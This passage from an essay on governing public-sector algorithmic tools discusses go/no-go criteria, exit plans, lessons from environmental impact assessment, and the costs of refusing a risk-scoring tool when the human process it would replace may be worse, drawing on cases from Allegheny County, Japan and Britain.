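Kishimoto and Kudo partly blame the culture of Japanese government for the difficulty of stopping projects. Officials work on the assumption that the administration does not make mistakes, so cancelling a project can seem unthinkable and can seriously damage the career of whoever is in charge. Programmes then continue after staff have noticed that they do not work well. Kishimoto and Kudo propose setting go/no-go criteria in advance, along with a way to scale down or stop quickly and a procedure for recording why a project failed and what others can learn from it.

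Criteria set in advance would especially help with the career problem. An official who stops a project on personal judgement has to defend that judgement to superiors who supported the project. If those superiors have already signed a rule that requires stopping the project if the results fall below a certain level, the official only has to report the results. The proposal is untested. A determined minister could still change the rule, but the change would be visible.

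An exit plan also has to cover the work the system was doing. Johnson and colleagues found that stand-alone products such as chatbots were much easier to abandon than algorithms that other procedures depended on. After the Arkansas ruling, officials had to quickly create a new process for assessing people, which included training human assessors. An agency that keeps its old procedure running during a pilot avoids this problem and also keeps a comparison group.

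People affected during the trial also need attention. In most of the cases Johnson and colleagues studied where a system had been in use, the organisation did not review the decisions the system had influenced. British exam boards were an exception, because after protests they replaced the grades an algorithm had produced with teachers' assessments. A plan for a pilot on benefit applicants could name the person who will re-examine flagged cases if the model fails, and set aside staff time for this.

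### What environmental assessment suggests

Environmental assessment has a much longer record than AI assessment. The US National Environmental Policy Act, passed in 1969, requires an assessment of major federal projects, including private ones that need federal money or permits. Congress gave the law forceful aims for improving the environment.

The courts require an agency to examine the environmental damage a project would do, but they don't bind it to the law's aims, so it can go ahead once the review is done. Selbst recounts that in 1980 the Supreme Court overturned a ruling that would have given environmental factors decisive weight. The EU's AI Act follows a similar pattern with its duty to assess fundamental rights.

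A procedural duty can still change projects, because a full environmental impact statement is expensive. The legal scholar Bradley Karkkainen, whose argument Selbst summarises, points out that developers can do a much shorter assessment if they adopt protective measures that authorities have accepted before. Many therefore have a reason to reduce the damage before the formal review begins. A refusal rate does not capture this deterrent effect. Karkkainen's argument explains the incentives but does not show how much damage they prevented.

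Selbst suggests a similar shortcut for AI, in which companies would get a lighter assessment if they build systems in ways that earlier reviews found adequate. This would work better for some requirements than others. An approved method of storing data securely should be adequate in the next project too, but a model's accuracy may not carry over, because another agency has different records and clients.

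The record of social impact assessment, which grew out of environmental assessment, better supports the sceptics. A review of the field by Ana Maria Esteves, Daniel Franks and Frank Vanclay, which Selbst cites, found that assessments often disappoint people who expect a real discussion of whether a project is acceptable. The public tends to see them at best as a way to make small improvements and at worst as a weak attempt to justify the project. Repeated consultation can also exhaust communities, particularly when several projects arrive at once.

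For AI, this history is a reason to expect more changes to projects than refusals, unless the law gives someone the power to refuse.

### When the human process is worse

Refusing a system leaves the existing process in place, and that process may be worse. An ethics review of the child-risk tool in Allegheny County, quoted by Pandey and Saxena, found "significant ethical issues" in choosing a less accurate way of predicting risk. If a tool would find abused children whom staff miss, mistakenly refusing it harms those children, and nobody will be able to identify them afterwards.

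Pandey and Saxena reply that the argument assumes what critics dispute. The ethics review compared methods of predicting risk, but did not address whether signs of poverty should count as signs of danger to a child. Better accuracy will not persuade someone who considers counting them this way wrong in principle. The reply is weaker when a critic's only objection is that the tool makes mistakes, because staff make mistakes too.

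Choosing the right comparison is difficult. Pandey and Saxena cite a separate study of the Allegheny tool, which found that the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% disparity in investigation rates between Black and white children. Workers using the tool reduced the disparity to 9%. Critics could cite the 20%, and supporters of using the tool with human judgement the 9%. Neither figure shows what workers would have done without a score, which is the process that a refusal would leave in place.

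According to a 2020 survey that Kishimoto and Kudo describe, almost all child consultation centres in Japan used a risk assessment form when deciding on custody, but they filled it in at different times and in different ways. Only about one in ten of the centres using such a form took steps to make staff score it consistently. Postponing the AI tool was still right because its scores often seemed too low, but the postponement did not address this inconsistency. A common scoring guide and regular checks between offices would have helped whether or not the centres used AI.

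Public anger can make a mistaken refusal more likely. When a four-year-old girl died in Mie prefecture in 2023, news reports emphasised that an AI system had given her case a figure of 39%, and many readers concluded that staff had left her at home because of it. Kishimoto and Kudo show that staff had decided against custody the day before they obtained the figure, more than a year before her death. The official inquiry found that the AI analysis had played almost no part in the decision and recommended making better use of such tools. If the prefecture had scrapped the system in response to the headlines, it would have left the actual weaknesses in place.

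A short calculation shows why a refusal for lack of evidence should usually lead to a test. Suppose reviewers think there is a 30% chance that a tool would help staff find 6 more children at risk in every 1,000 referrals, and a 70% chance that it would mislead them into missing 4 more. Deploying it now would mean, on average,

0.3 × 6 − 0.7 × 4 = −1,

or one fewer child found per 1,000 referrals. Refusing is better than deploying. But if a test on past cases could reliably show which of the two is true, the agency could deploy the tool only if it helped, and would find 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 more children per 1,000 on average. A permanent refusal gives up that gain. The numbers are invented, and the calculation does not apply to a system that would be wrong to use even if it worked.

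An organisation that refuses a system for lack of evidence should name the missing evidence, say who will collect it and set a date to review the decision. Meanwhile, it should measure the errors of its existing process. The random checks that Amsterdam proposed for its welfare recipients would do this without a model.
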